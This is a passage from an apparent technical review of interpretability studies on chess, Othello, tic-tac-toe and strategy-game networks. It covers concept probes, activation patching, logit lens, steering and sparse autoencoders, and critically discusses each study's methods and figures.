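- the four from their small-board study (material advantage, a mate threat, a threat to the opponent's queen, and being in check);
- a threat to the player's own queen;
- doubled pawns (two pawns on the same file), for each player separately;
- an open file on which both players have rooks.

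Random labels served as a control. The paper reports that the network first learns to represent check strongly, and soon afterwards threats to both queens. It represents the pawn concepts more strongly in the earlier layers.

The reported "striking similarity" between Leela and AlphaZero comes from comparing the plots by eye. Leela's checkpoints can't be matched to AlphaZero's because the number of games between checkpoints varies. The plots can therefore show that a concept develops in a similar way in both networks, but not that it appears after a similar amount of training.

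Comparing only the final checkpoints would avoid this problem. For each concept, a researcher could correlate the two networks' scores across their 20 layers. The correlation between AlphaZero's two runs would show how much similarity to expect.

The two studies also differ in the penalties applied to their probes. Hammersborg and Strümke tried 0.01 and 0.001 and describe this as the same procedure as the AlphaZero study, but McGrath and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no concepts. The weakest penalty for Leela's probes was therefore a tenth of the weakest for AlphaZero's, which might raise Leela's scores for concepts that are spread over many activations.

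The replication is still useful because a different group of developers trained the agent with different code. It supports the general finding that probes can detect simple chess concepts in a strong self-trained network. It doesn't test the more surprising findings, such as the high $r^2$ for Stockfish's score or the concepts that fade, because all eight of its concepts are simple yes-or-no properties.

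### Hiding pieces from the network

The same paper introduces a way to find out which pieces a network uses, without concept labels. Hammersborg and Strümke train two networks together. The first, the masker, takes the whole board as input and selects which pieces to show. The second chooses a move based only on those pieces.

The board has 768 piece inputs, one for each combination of square, kind of piece and side. For each input $s_i$, the masker produces a probability $P_i$. The program then draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and sets

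$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_i < P_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second network receives $m_i s_i$ in place of $s_i$, so a hidden piece looks like an empty square. Training reduces a loss of the form

$$\text{error in the predicted policy} + \beta\sum_i P_i$$

The second term penalises the masker for showing pieces, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the probabilities form a map of the board, with high values for the pieces that the network supposedly needs.

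A tiny change in $P_i$ usually leaves the random mask value $m_i$ unchanged, so training gets no useful gradient. Hammersborg and Strümke use a standard approximation that ignores the threshold when calculating the gradient. They report that training was often unstable, and that a smaller masker and a lower learning rate helped.

The method guarantees that the second network never receives a hidden piece. However, this is a new network that learns to imitate a trained chess network's policy with pieces missing from its input. The original network always receives the whole board and may use pieces that the imitator does not need.

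Hammersborg and Strümke concede that the two networks may learn to disguise information instead of removing it, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the masker hides the black king only when it is on g8. The second network can then infer that a missing king is on g8. The map marks the missing king as unimportant, although the network can determine exactly where it is.

Something like this seems to happen in one of their chess puzzles, where white can checkmate in one move. The map gives the black king low importance, even though it is the piece to be mated. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its importance rose. They think the network infers that the king is in its usual place next to the rook.

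A separate classifier could measure how much information remains by predicting the hidden pieces' positions from the masked board alone. If its predictions were usually correct, a low value on the map would mean only that the network can do without seeing the piece, not that the piece is irrelevant to the move.

### A network that did not learn by self-play

Pálsson and Björnsson probed the network in Stockfish 14.1, which is much shallower than AlphaZero's and outputs an evaluation of the position but no policy. Stockfish's developers train such networks on stored sets of positions, including one generated by Leela Chess Zero, whereas a self-play agent learns from games it generates as it improves. If some of the stored data included evaluations from Stockfish's hand-written formula, the network could have learned human concepts from them.

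Pálsson and Björnsson sampled 100,000 positions from the Leela set and fitted linear probes to the network's input and its first hidden layer. They penalised the squares of the weights, which doesn't force most weights to zero. The input baseline is particularly important here because the input lists each piece together with the position of a king. In the earlier example with one king and one rook, a single input could correspond to "king on e1 and rook on e8", so a linear probe could decode check from the input alone.

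Every hand-written concept scored higher after the first layer than at the input. "Winnable", an adjustment for endgames that are difficult to win, improved the most, and its score more than quadrupled. The score for "space", which measures safe squares in the centre, barely improved. King safety and threats had low scores in most phases of the game.

The researchers also tried to explain the network's evaluation as a weighted sum of the hand-written concepts. They measured each concept's importance by its Shapley value, which is its average contribution to $r^2$ over all combinations of the other concepts. Material contributes 0.412 for the network, compared with 0.573 for the hand-written formula. King safety contributes 0.019 for the network, compared with 0.086 for the formula.

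According to the paper's text, the concepts together explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation. But the published Shapley values, which should add up to the total $r^2$, add up to about 0.75, so it is unclear how much the network disagrees with the formula.

Despite the low figures for king safety, Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network has its own, more effective way of assessing it. They inspected positions where the network and the formula disagreed about which side was clearly better, and found that the network was better at judging forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote.

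They also use these positions to challenge the AlphaZero study, in which McGrath and colleagues connect AlphaZero's look-ahead with training the policy to match the search. Stockfish's network has no policy and still seems to recognise tactics, so predicting moves can't be necessary for this. That makes sense, because predicting the result of a game requires taking account of what is about to happen. However, the evidence comes from examples the researchers inspected by hand, and the probe for threats didn't score well.

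### Comparing the three board sizes

The table compares the four concepts that the small-board and AlphaZero studies share. For AlphaZero, the times for check and the two threats come from the general pattern that McGrath and colleagues describe, not from separate measurements of each concept. A dash means the researchers show the result only in a plot.

| Concept | Agent | When it becomes readable | Where in the network | Does the score keep rising? |
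|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 4×5 | First, early in training | – | No |
| | 6×6 | Before training | – | Yes |
| | AlphaZero | After training begins, for the difference in material | Rises with depth | – |
| Threat to the opponent's queen | 4×5 | After about 7,500 games | – | No |
| | 6×6 | During training | Mainly first layers | Yes |
| | AlphaZero | From about 32,000 steps | Rises over the first layers | Levels off by about 128,000 steps |
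| Mate threat | 4×5 | After about 12,500 games | – | No |
| | 6×6 | Before training | – | Yes |
| | AlphaZero | From about 32,000 steps | Rises through all layers | Levels off by about 128,000 steps |
| Being in check | 4×5 | Weak throughout | – | No |
| | 6×6 | Weak at first | Mainly last layers | Yes |
| | AlphaZero | From about 32,000 steps | Rises over the first layers | Levels off by about 128,000 steps |

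The threat to the queen is the concept that recurs most consistently across the networks. It becomes readable during training in both small agents and in AlphaZero and Leela, and in the 6×6 agent and AlphaZero this happens in the early layers. But all the studies define the concept in nearly the same way, so each probe might partly detect whether the opponent has a queen at all.

**The concepts appear in a different order.** Check is the first concept that Leela represents strongly, but the 4×5 agent hardly represents it even at the end. This is a problem for any explanation in which concepts always appear in order of simplicity.

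**Check appears in different layers of the two networks.** Hammersborg and Strümke found it mainly in the last layers of the 6×6 network, while AlphaZero's score for check already rises over the first layers. They nevertheless write that their pattern agrees with the AlphaZero results. They also suggest that check belongs near the outputs because it limits which moves are legal, but given the AlphaZero scores, this doesn't apply to chess networks in general.

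**AlphaZero trained on far more games than the 6×6 agent.** Its original training run used 44 million games, so 32,000 of a million steps correspond to more than a million games. The 6×6 agent played only 200,000 in total. Hammersborg and Strümke think that the 6×6 agent's concepts keep developing because a larger board requires more experience. AlphaZero is consistent with this explanation, since its concepts need far more games to appear. Its scores also level off eventually, so the 6×6 agent's might have done the same with more training.

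Probes can read the mate threat from the 6×6 network even before training, which Hammersborg and Strümke attribute to skip connections and a larger network. AlphaZero also has skip connections, and it has four times as many filters per layer. But McGrath and colleagues describe low scores before training as the usual pattern in their plots, which include the mate threat, so neither feature seems to be enough on its own.

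The probing positions may be a better explanation. Many of the small-board positions come from weak agents, whose games are often lopsided, so a probe for mate threats may gain a lot of accuracy by detecting a material advantage instead. It would gain less in games between strong players, where material is closer to even.

Human games might also make check easier to detect. Players usually castle early, which often puts the king on g1, or g8 for black. If the king were on that square in 30% of the positions with a check, an activation for "king in check on this square" would be positive in 15% of a balanced data set. That is well above the 4% that a probe needs at a penalty of 0.01 if the activation is 1. Neither small game has castling, so their kings may be spread over more squares.

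Hammersborg and Strümke argue that probes detect check more easily on larger boards because of the ratio of legal to illegal moves. The order of the three boards fits that explanation. But the number of filters also increases with board size, from 32 to 64 to 256, as does the amount of training, so comparing the three agents can't show which difference is responsible.

The effect of the positions would be easiest to isolate, because Leela's checkpoints are public. A researcher could probe them once on human games and once on noisy self-play games, using the same concepts and penalty. To isolate the effect of board size, a researcher would have to train the same network design on all three boards and use self-play positions for each.

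## Causes of play and unlabelled concepts in large chess networks

A concept probe can't show what causes a network to choose a move, and it finds only concepts that a researcher has already defined. To study the causes of moves in full-size chess networks, researchers have copied activations from one position into another. To look for concepts that nobody has defined, they have used an algorithm to pick out recurring patterns, which people then name.

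### Activation patching on one puzzle

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network looks ahead to future moves when it runs without tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It has a separate set of 768 activations for each square, so researchers can edit the activations for one square and leave those for the other 63 alone. It learnt to imitate the search results of an earlier Leela network, so it is not strictly a self-play agent.

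In one of their puzzles, white can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and white then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should contain something about h4 while it is still choosing the first move. *Activation patching* tests this as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
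2. Change one detail of the board, in this case on h6, that strongly affects which move the network prefers. Run the network again and record its activations.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle, but at one layer replace the activations of a single square with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how far the probability of the knight move falls.

A large fall means the replaced activations carried information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues measure the fall in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move.

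The researchers tried many small changes to each board and kept those that strongly affected Leela but had little effect on a smaller, weaker Leela network. Changing a simple pattern that both networks recognise should affect both, so this filter favours changes that affect what only the stronger network does.

In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect because the two boards differ only there. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important. In the last layers, g6 becomes important because the network's output for a move depends only on the move's starting and ending squares.

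### The evidence for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and the weaker network doesn't. At layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, they set aside that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, and took the largest effect from any of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. This effect averaged 0.55, enough to take 50% down to 37%. The gap is convincing because the comparison uses the most influential of those 61 squares in every puzzle.

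They also investigated how this information reaches the first move. In a transformer, *attention heads* copy information between squares, and each head has a 64×64 table that sets how much each square takes from every other. One head in layer 12 often copies from the second move's destination to the first move's. Setting that entry to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network must have other routes for this information. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) identified more heads that take part.

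Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. For example, 29 "rook heads" connect squares a rook's move apart. In each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads matching the piece that would make the later move from carrying information out of that move's destination. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

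Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the player's second move would land. It scores pairs of squares, much as an attention head does:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,\mathbf{h}_{t_1}\big)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the destinations of the first and third moves (counting black's reply), $\mathbf{h}_y$ is the list of activations for square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with at most 15% on a network with random parameters.

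The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, so it is weak evidence about quiet positions. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. Black's reply lands on the same square as white's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The effects are weaker in the other selected puzzles.

These results also leave open whether the network imagines future positions. As with AlphaZero's decodable mate threats, the network might only be combining facts about the current board. The rook-head results make a purely static pattern less likely, because the network seems to use what a rook on h4 would attack before the rook is there. But Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the algorithm and didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play.

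### Solutions the network finds and then drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, in the 2026 version of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network on puzzles it gets wrong. Their main tool, the *logit lens*, shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keep the steps that rescale the activations, and pass the result to the policy head. This gives a complete policy for every layer, and each one can play chess.

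The policies played a tournament from 200 standard openings. When each policy always played its top move, the rating rose from 351 Elo for the raw input to 993 at layer 5, and then only to 1,117 by layer 11. The last three layers raised it to 2,268.

On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the final policy solved 88.6%. In some of the puzzles it failed, an intermediate layer gave the full solution but later layers overrode it. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They collected another 8,648 of them using filters like those in the look-ahead study. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these, and the network prefers a quiet move in 68.3%.

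The network still shows signs of look-ahead on forgotten puzzles. The probe for the later move reaches 79% on these puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. In one puzzle, zeroing the single attention entry in layer 12 reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore raised the correct move's odds about sixfold, even though the network chose another move.

**What overrides the solution?** Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they calculated how much each layer's policy tends to change one of Stockfish's hand-written scores:

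$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$'s policy gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change in the score if the player makes that move. If a policy gives 70% to a move that reduces king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that increases it by 10, the expected change is −11. Early and middle layers favour attacking moves. Later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

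They then pushed the network's activations against these preferences:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, r\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}$$

The vector $\mathbf{g}$, calculated on ordinary positions, not puzzles, is the average direction in which a change to the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for the concept, and $r$ is the average length of the layer's activations. The best result came from reducing the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats, with $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13. This raised the solve rate to 92.4% on puzzles not used to choose the settings, while random directions helped much less. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

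This shows that making the network more aggressive recovers many solutions, but not that caution caused every one of the original mistakes. The edit also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Across all 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129, and the published percentages imply that about 240 of the 519 were for puzzles no layer had solved. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so a more aggressive network should do better on them whether or not an earlier layer had found the solution. Still, the recovery rate is nearly twice as high for forgotten puzzles (62.4% in this set), as the explanation predicts.

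An intermediate layer may also have solved some of these puzzles by luck. A policy biased towards checks and captures will sometimes choose the right sacrifice without computing why it works, and this could happen at any of more than a dozen layers in each puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues looked at forgotten puzzles where patching revealed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. Cutting the one attention entry removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, so those solutions clearly depended on information about the later move. The rest might depend on other heads or on simpler heuristics.

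They also checked whether training had taught the network the wrong answer. On forgotten puzzles, the self-play search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training target would have favoured the solution. The network probably never encountered these positions in training, and a preference for cautious moves that usually works carried over to them. The last layer usually helps, adding about 600 Elo to the policy's rating.

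Jenner and colleagues show that information about a later move contributes to the network's choice when it solves a puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues show that the same kind of information can be present, and raise the probability of the right move, without being enough to decide the choice. If look-ahead multiplies the right move's odds by six and other computations divide them by twenty, both findings are true and the network plays the wrong move. The second study rules out the stronger conclusion that a network with a working look-ahead mechanism will play the move it favours.

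### Matrix factorisation

The steering experiment still relied on Stockfish's list of concepts. To look for patterns without such a list, McGrath and colleagues applied *non-negative matrix factorisation* to AlphaZero's activations. The method starts from a table $H$ with one row for every square of every position and one column for each of the layer's 256 channels. It looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to $H$:

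$$H \approx WF, \qquad W \ge 0,\ F \ge 0$$

Each row of $F$ is a pattern across the channels, and $W$ gives the strength of each pattern on each square. For example, suppose three squares have the activations (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3). The patterns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) are enough to describe all three squares, because the third square's activations are the sum of the other two.

Non-negative matrix factorization, which breaks activations into patterns and their strengths, suits AlphaZero because ReLU makes its activations zero or positive. Neither the patterns nor their strengths can be negative, so one pattern can't cancel another, and the patterns tend to correspond to separate parts of the position. A researcher can draw each pattern's strengths on a chessboard and try to work out what the pattern represents.

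Finding the patterns requires no labels, but a person still has to interpret them and can easily mistake something messier for a familiar concept. The researcher also has to choose the number of patterns, and changing that number can split or merge them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A network may represent more concepts than it has channels, as long as only a few apply at once. A sparse autoencoder allows for this by using many more features than there are activations. It computes

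$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of activations from the network, $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of features, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is an attempt to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them. Training minimises

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

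The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most features at zero. The second term is the same kind of penalty that makes a concept probe sparse, but it applies to the features of each position rather than to the probe's weights.

Researchers usually judge the features by looking at the inputs that activate them most. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used board games to replace this judgement with a score. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on each of two small transformers, Othello-GPT and a similar network that learnt to predict the text of 16 million human chess games. Neither network learnt by self-play, and neither receives the board as input.

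The researchers wrote programs for about 1,000 properties, according to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, the first author's own account. Most are simple, such as "there is a knight on f3". Others concern strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned. For each property, they found the feature that detects it best and recorded its F1 score. *Coverage* is the average of these scores:

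$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ \max_i F_1(f_i, g)$$

where $G$ is the set of properties. A feature counts as active when it exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum value.

A second score, *board reconstruction*, uses every feature that is at least 95% precise for some piece on some square. When such a feature is active, the method puts that piece on that square. The score is the F1 of the completed board. The table gives the best results for piece placement.

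| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random networks show that the trained networks' features reflect something learnt. The large gap between coverage and reconstruction in the trained networks comes from features that represent combinations. One feature in the chess network is active when there is a white knight on f3 and, at higher values, also a black bishop on g4. A feature that is active only for this pair might be active in just 30% of the positions with a knight on f3. Its F1 score for the knight would then be 0.46, even though the knight is there every time the feature is active. Several such features can together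 recover the knight in most positions, so reconstruction stays high.

Low coverage is therefore not necessarily a fault. The network may represent common groups of pieces, as strong human players do, and an autoencoder that reproduced those concepts would then get a low score. Linear probes show that the network encodes piece placement, but the evidence for strategic concepts is less clear. Reconstruction reached an F1 of 0.92 for whether an *en passant* capture (a special pawn capture) is available, but only 0.20 for whether a piece is pinned. Karvonen acknowledges that the chess network may not represent every such concept.

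The benchmark's reconstruction score excludes pieces on their starting squares, because the network can guess these from the move number. Including them made the score misleading. It rose from 0.01 to 0.52 for an autoencoder on the first layer, although that layer contains hardly any information about the board.

Comparing types of autoencoder is difficult too. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses the same benchmark on Othello-GPT. The eight types it trained with their usual settings had averages of 32.5 to 1,808 active features. A difference in score could come from the number of active features rather than the design, so the study compares the designs at equal sparsity.

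The scaling of the activations also matters. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) built artificial data from known factors and stretched some directions by up to 100 times as much as others. The average match between the learned features and the true factors fell from 0.913 to 0.506, although the stretched data contained the same information. A concept may therefore be missing from the learned features because of how the researcher prepared the activations.

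### Autoencoders on Leela

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies the method to an earlier, convolutional Leela network. It compares pairs of continuations, one optimal and one worse, to find features that separate good play from bad. This is a sensible way to narrow down thousands of features, but some of those it finds might detect the result of good play rather than a plan, because a good continuation usually leaves the player with more material and a safer king. The analysis is mainly qualitative, and in a workshop poster Poupart (2024) lists better autoencoders and a benchmark for the features as next steps.

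Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested their features with explicit rules. They studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network than the one in the look-ahead studies. Their models use a sparse set of features to predict each layer's output from its input, rather than to rebuild the layer's activations, so they can trace how one feature affects later ones.

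Some features match a simple rule perfectly, such as "opponent's knight on this square". Tactical features match less well. A feature labelled as a threat of checkmate by the opponent's queen was right 67% of the time it was active, but it was active on only 10% of the squares that fit the rule. Lin and colleagues attribute such low figures to the concept being split among several narrower features. Counting the remaining squares on which those narrower features are active would be an easy check. If there were few, the label would probably be wrong.

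The published features are also a selection. *Chessformer* reduces this problem for a similar model of a network called MAIA-3 by annotating the first 20 features in each layer. The features are in arbitrary order, so the sample isn't hand-picked.

In the main case study, white can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Without search, BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues found a feature that marks squares the opponent's rook defends, and copied its activation to h7. The probability of the checkmating move then fell to 9.3%, as expected if the network now treats h7 as defended.

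They also found that white's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, lowers the probability the network gives to the checkmating move. Removing that pawn's feature raised the probability to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. They conclude that the network gives too much weight to defensive duties, which would fit the preference for caution that Sandmann and colleagues found in an older Leela network.

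The evidence that the pawn matters is strong, but the explanation is less certain. In a test of that explanation, making the network treat g7 as open to attack by a rook should have discouraged the pawn capture, but it lowered the capture's probability by only about three percentage points. The evidence also comes from a single position chosen for study, so it can't show how often caution is the reason for a missed win.

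### Small self-play agents

The nearest example for a small self-play agent is *Alpha Zero SAE*, a code repository by the GitHub user pavanyellow. It contains an AlphaZero-style agent for 6×6 Othello, which trains in 15 minutes on a laptop, and 25 autoencoders with between 256 and 4,096 features. According to the documentation, the features look more interpretable when the autoencoders have medium sizes and penalties, but no test of any concept is reported. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, studies the same board size, but its network learnt from lists of moves.

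Karvonen and colleagues' scores could be adapted to the Othello agent by changing the properties they test for. Piece placement is a good test for a network that never sees the board, but an AlphaZero-style agent receives the board as input, so recovering piece placement would prove little. Better targets would be properties the agent has to work out, such as whether a move is legal or whether the opponent can ever flip a particular disc. An untrained copy of the agent would serve as the control, as with probes.

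Xiao and Wilson trained autoencoders on small networks that play Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. The features they selected for steering changed the networks' choices less than the best random directions did, which is a reason to test such features in play as well.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers who use a factorisation or an autoencoder name a pattern after looking at examples, so they are likely to overlook concepts that chess players don't already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, tried to teach them to four grandmasters, and concluded that people can learn from knowledge hidden in such a system. If players solve more puzzles after studying examples of a concept, they have learnt something useful from the examples, even if nobody can put the concept into words.

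Four players is a very small sample. If the teaching had no effect, and each player were equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve up to one time in 16. The size of the improvement therefore matters more than its direction. Suppose each player attempts ten puzzles before the lesson and ten equally hard ones after it, with a 50% chance of solving each. A player who learnt nothing would solve at least two more puzzles after the lesson about a quarter of the time, but all four would do so only about once in 250 experiments.

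Large gains in all four players would show that some very strong players can benefit. The average gain would still be a poor estimate of how much a typical grandmaster would improve, because one unusually quick learner among four could shift it considerably.

Grandmasters who study AlphaZero's moves may improve because they get used to its style, or to the kind of puzzle in the test, rather than because they learn the concept. To separate these causes, a control group could study the same number of AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions before taking the same test.

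## Probes in language-model and driving agents

Hammersborg and Strümke argued in 2022 that concept probing should work with any layered network and in any environment, as long as a program can compute the concept. They named control problems, in which an agent steers a system such as a vehicle, as the next step. By 2026 other researchers had applied probes or related methods to language models that play games and to agents that drive simulated cars.

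Fitting a probe to these networks is no harder than fitting one to a chess agent. Interpreting its score is harder, because each project lacks some of what a small board offers:

| Agent | Exact labels? | Examples | Checkpoints | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chess agents | Yes | 500,000 positions per concept | From random parameters onwards | None |
| Language models trained on tic-tac-toe | Yes | All 5,478 legal positions | From the start of game training only | Text from before game training |
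| Language models in matrix games, poker and a word game | Yes | 1,168 to 4,000 games | None | Text |
| Language model trained on Diplomacy | No | 6,400 game records | Records from 25 stages of each run | Text from before game training |
| Self-play driving policy | Yes, to the nearest 12.5 metres | Millions of vehicle positions | Separate networks for different amounts of data | Recorded traffic scenes, but no human actions to copy |

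### Tic-tac-toe after reinforcement learning

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. The prompt describes a board in words, and the model writes some reasoning followed by a move. In the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depends on the answer's format, whether the move is legal, and whether it matches a solver's best move. This training is closer to that of the Chomp agents that Kong and colleagues trained on solver targets than to self-play.

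The strongest model chose a best move on 8% of boards before training and 72% afterwards. To find out what had changed inside it, Nagar and Tan tested how its activations reflect several properties of the board at successive training checkpoints. One property, the "strategic situation", covers both threats and winners and has five values: a finished win, a draw, a guaranteed win for the player to move, a threat the player must block, and a lost position without an immediate threat.

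In their main analysis, they passed the activations of a middle layer through a sparse autoencoder and flattened the result into a two-dimensional map. They then measured how well each property separates the boards along the map's main axis:

$$F = \frac{\text{variation between classes}\,/\,(K-1)}{\text{variation within classes}\,/\,(N-K)}$$

$N$ is the number of boards (5,478) and $K$ is the number of classes, such as two for whose turn it is. The table adds the share of the variation that each $F$ implies, assuming five strategic classes and 765 symmetry classes, each of which groups boards that are rotations or reflections of each other. The last column gives the scores of linear probes on the raw activations, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

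| Property | $F$, before → after | Implied share of variation | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 → 316 | 49% → 5% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 274 → 2,330 | 9% → 46% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Strategic situation | 82 → 194 | 6% → 12% | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Symmetry class | 26 → 12 | 81% → 66% | 0.70 → 0.70 (a test on pairs of boards) |

Nagar and Tan conclude that training rearranges information already explicit in the prompt and creates no new strategic abstractions. The probe scores support the first claim, since the model already represented the turn and the stage perfectly before training on the game.

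The $F$ values are less reliable. Rotating a board doesn't change its number of pieces, so the symmetry class determines both whose turn it is and the stage of the game. The class must therefore account for at least as much of the variation as either of them, and its $F$ is low only because the formula divides by 764. The growth of the stage axis may also depend on the map. When Nagar and Tan instead used the direction of greatest variation in the raw activations, the share for whose turn it is fell from 15% to 6%, but the share for the stage stayed near 20%.

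A behavioural test gives better evidence about symmetry. On pairs of equivalent boards with one best move each, the model chose corresponding moves about 60% of the time, whereas a player that fully used the symmetry would always do so. But the model found the best move on 62% of such boards. If its mistakes on the two boards were independent, it would get both right only 38% of the time, so its choices on equivalent boards are related. This may be only because equivalent boards are equally hard.

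**A simpler explanation for the flat strategy score is the timing of the probes.** They read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Unlike a chess network, which has to detect threats within its layers, this model can do so in the text it writes. In one example, it wrote out a conditional plan to force a win, though it also misdescribed the board. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that their probes would miss anything the model computes while writing. Probing the activations just before it outputs its move would be a fairer test of how well it represents threats.

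The score of 0.69 is also hard to interpret by itself. A finished win needs at least five pieces on the board, so a probe could beat guessing by counting pieces. Before game training, the model had already learnt from human text that probably includes discussions of tic-tac-toe, so it can't substitute for an untrained network. A copy with random parameters would show how much of the score comes from that text.

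Nagar and Tan also copied activations from one board to the other in 100 pairs. The boards in each pair differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. Copying the activations at layer 25 of 28 made the model play the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without the edit and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same edit at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

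They infer that the late layers turn the board into a move. However, they replaced activations only at the position where the model gives its answer. After an edit at layer 13, later layers can still copy information about the original board from the rest of the text. An edit at layer 25 may simply transfer a finished decision, much like editing the next-action channels in the Sokoban agent.

### Hidden strategies, cards and roles

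*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* probes three larger language models that had no special training for the games in the study. The probes predict quantities that the models can't see:

- **Repeated matrix games:** two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives their payoffs. The probes predict how often the opponent plays each action, which of two types the opponent is, or the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating).
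- **A larger version of Kuhn poker:** three players bet on single cards from a 20-card deck. The probes predict an opponent's card.
- **The Chameleon:** four players give one-word clues about a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know it. The researchers decode the secret word and the chameleon's identity.

The researchers set or can calculate these quantities, so the labels are as exact as in chess. Data is scarcer, with only 2,600 training games for the matrix-game probes.

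When the researchers asked the models directly about each quantity, the models' answers were less accurate than the probes in four of the five main comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used the model's existing word representations instead of a trained probe. A linear predictor fitted to the visible game information did nearly as well as the probes on the opponent's action frequencies, but stayed near chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type. Like the raw-board baseline in chess, this control doesn't replace a comparison with an untrained network.

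The probes identified the opponent's type with over 75% accuracy in the larger models when the two types differed only in how often they played each action. Accuracy fell below 65% when the types also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds. When the model had to derive each type's strategy from a payoff table, accuracy was sometimes nearly random.

The researchers also compared changes in the decoded belief with Bayes' rule. If $\pi_1(a)$ and $\pi_2(a)$ are the probabilities that each type plays action $a$, seeing that action should change the log odds of type 1 by

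$$\Lambda = \log\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)}$$

If type 1 plays A 80% of the time and type 2 plays it 40% of the time, seeing A should add log 2 to the log odds of type 1, which raises a 50% belief in type 1 to 67%. The change in log odds should be the same in round 1 and round 20. In the models, the correlation between actual and ideal changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and the changes became too small.

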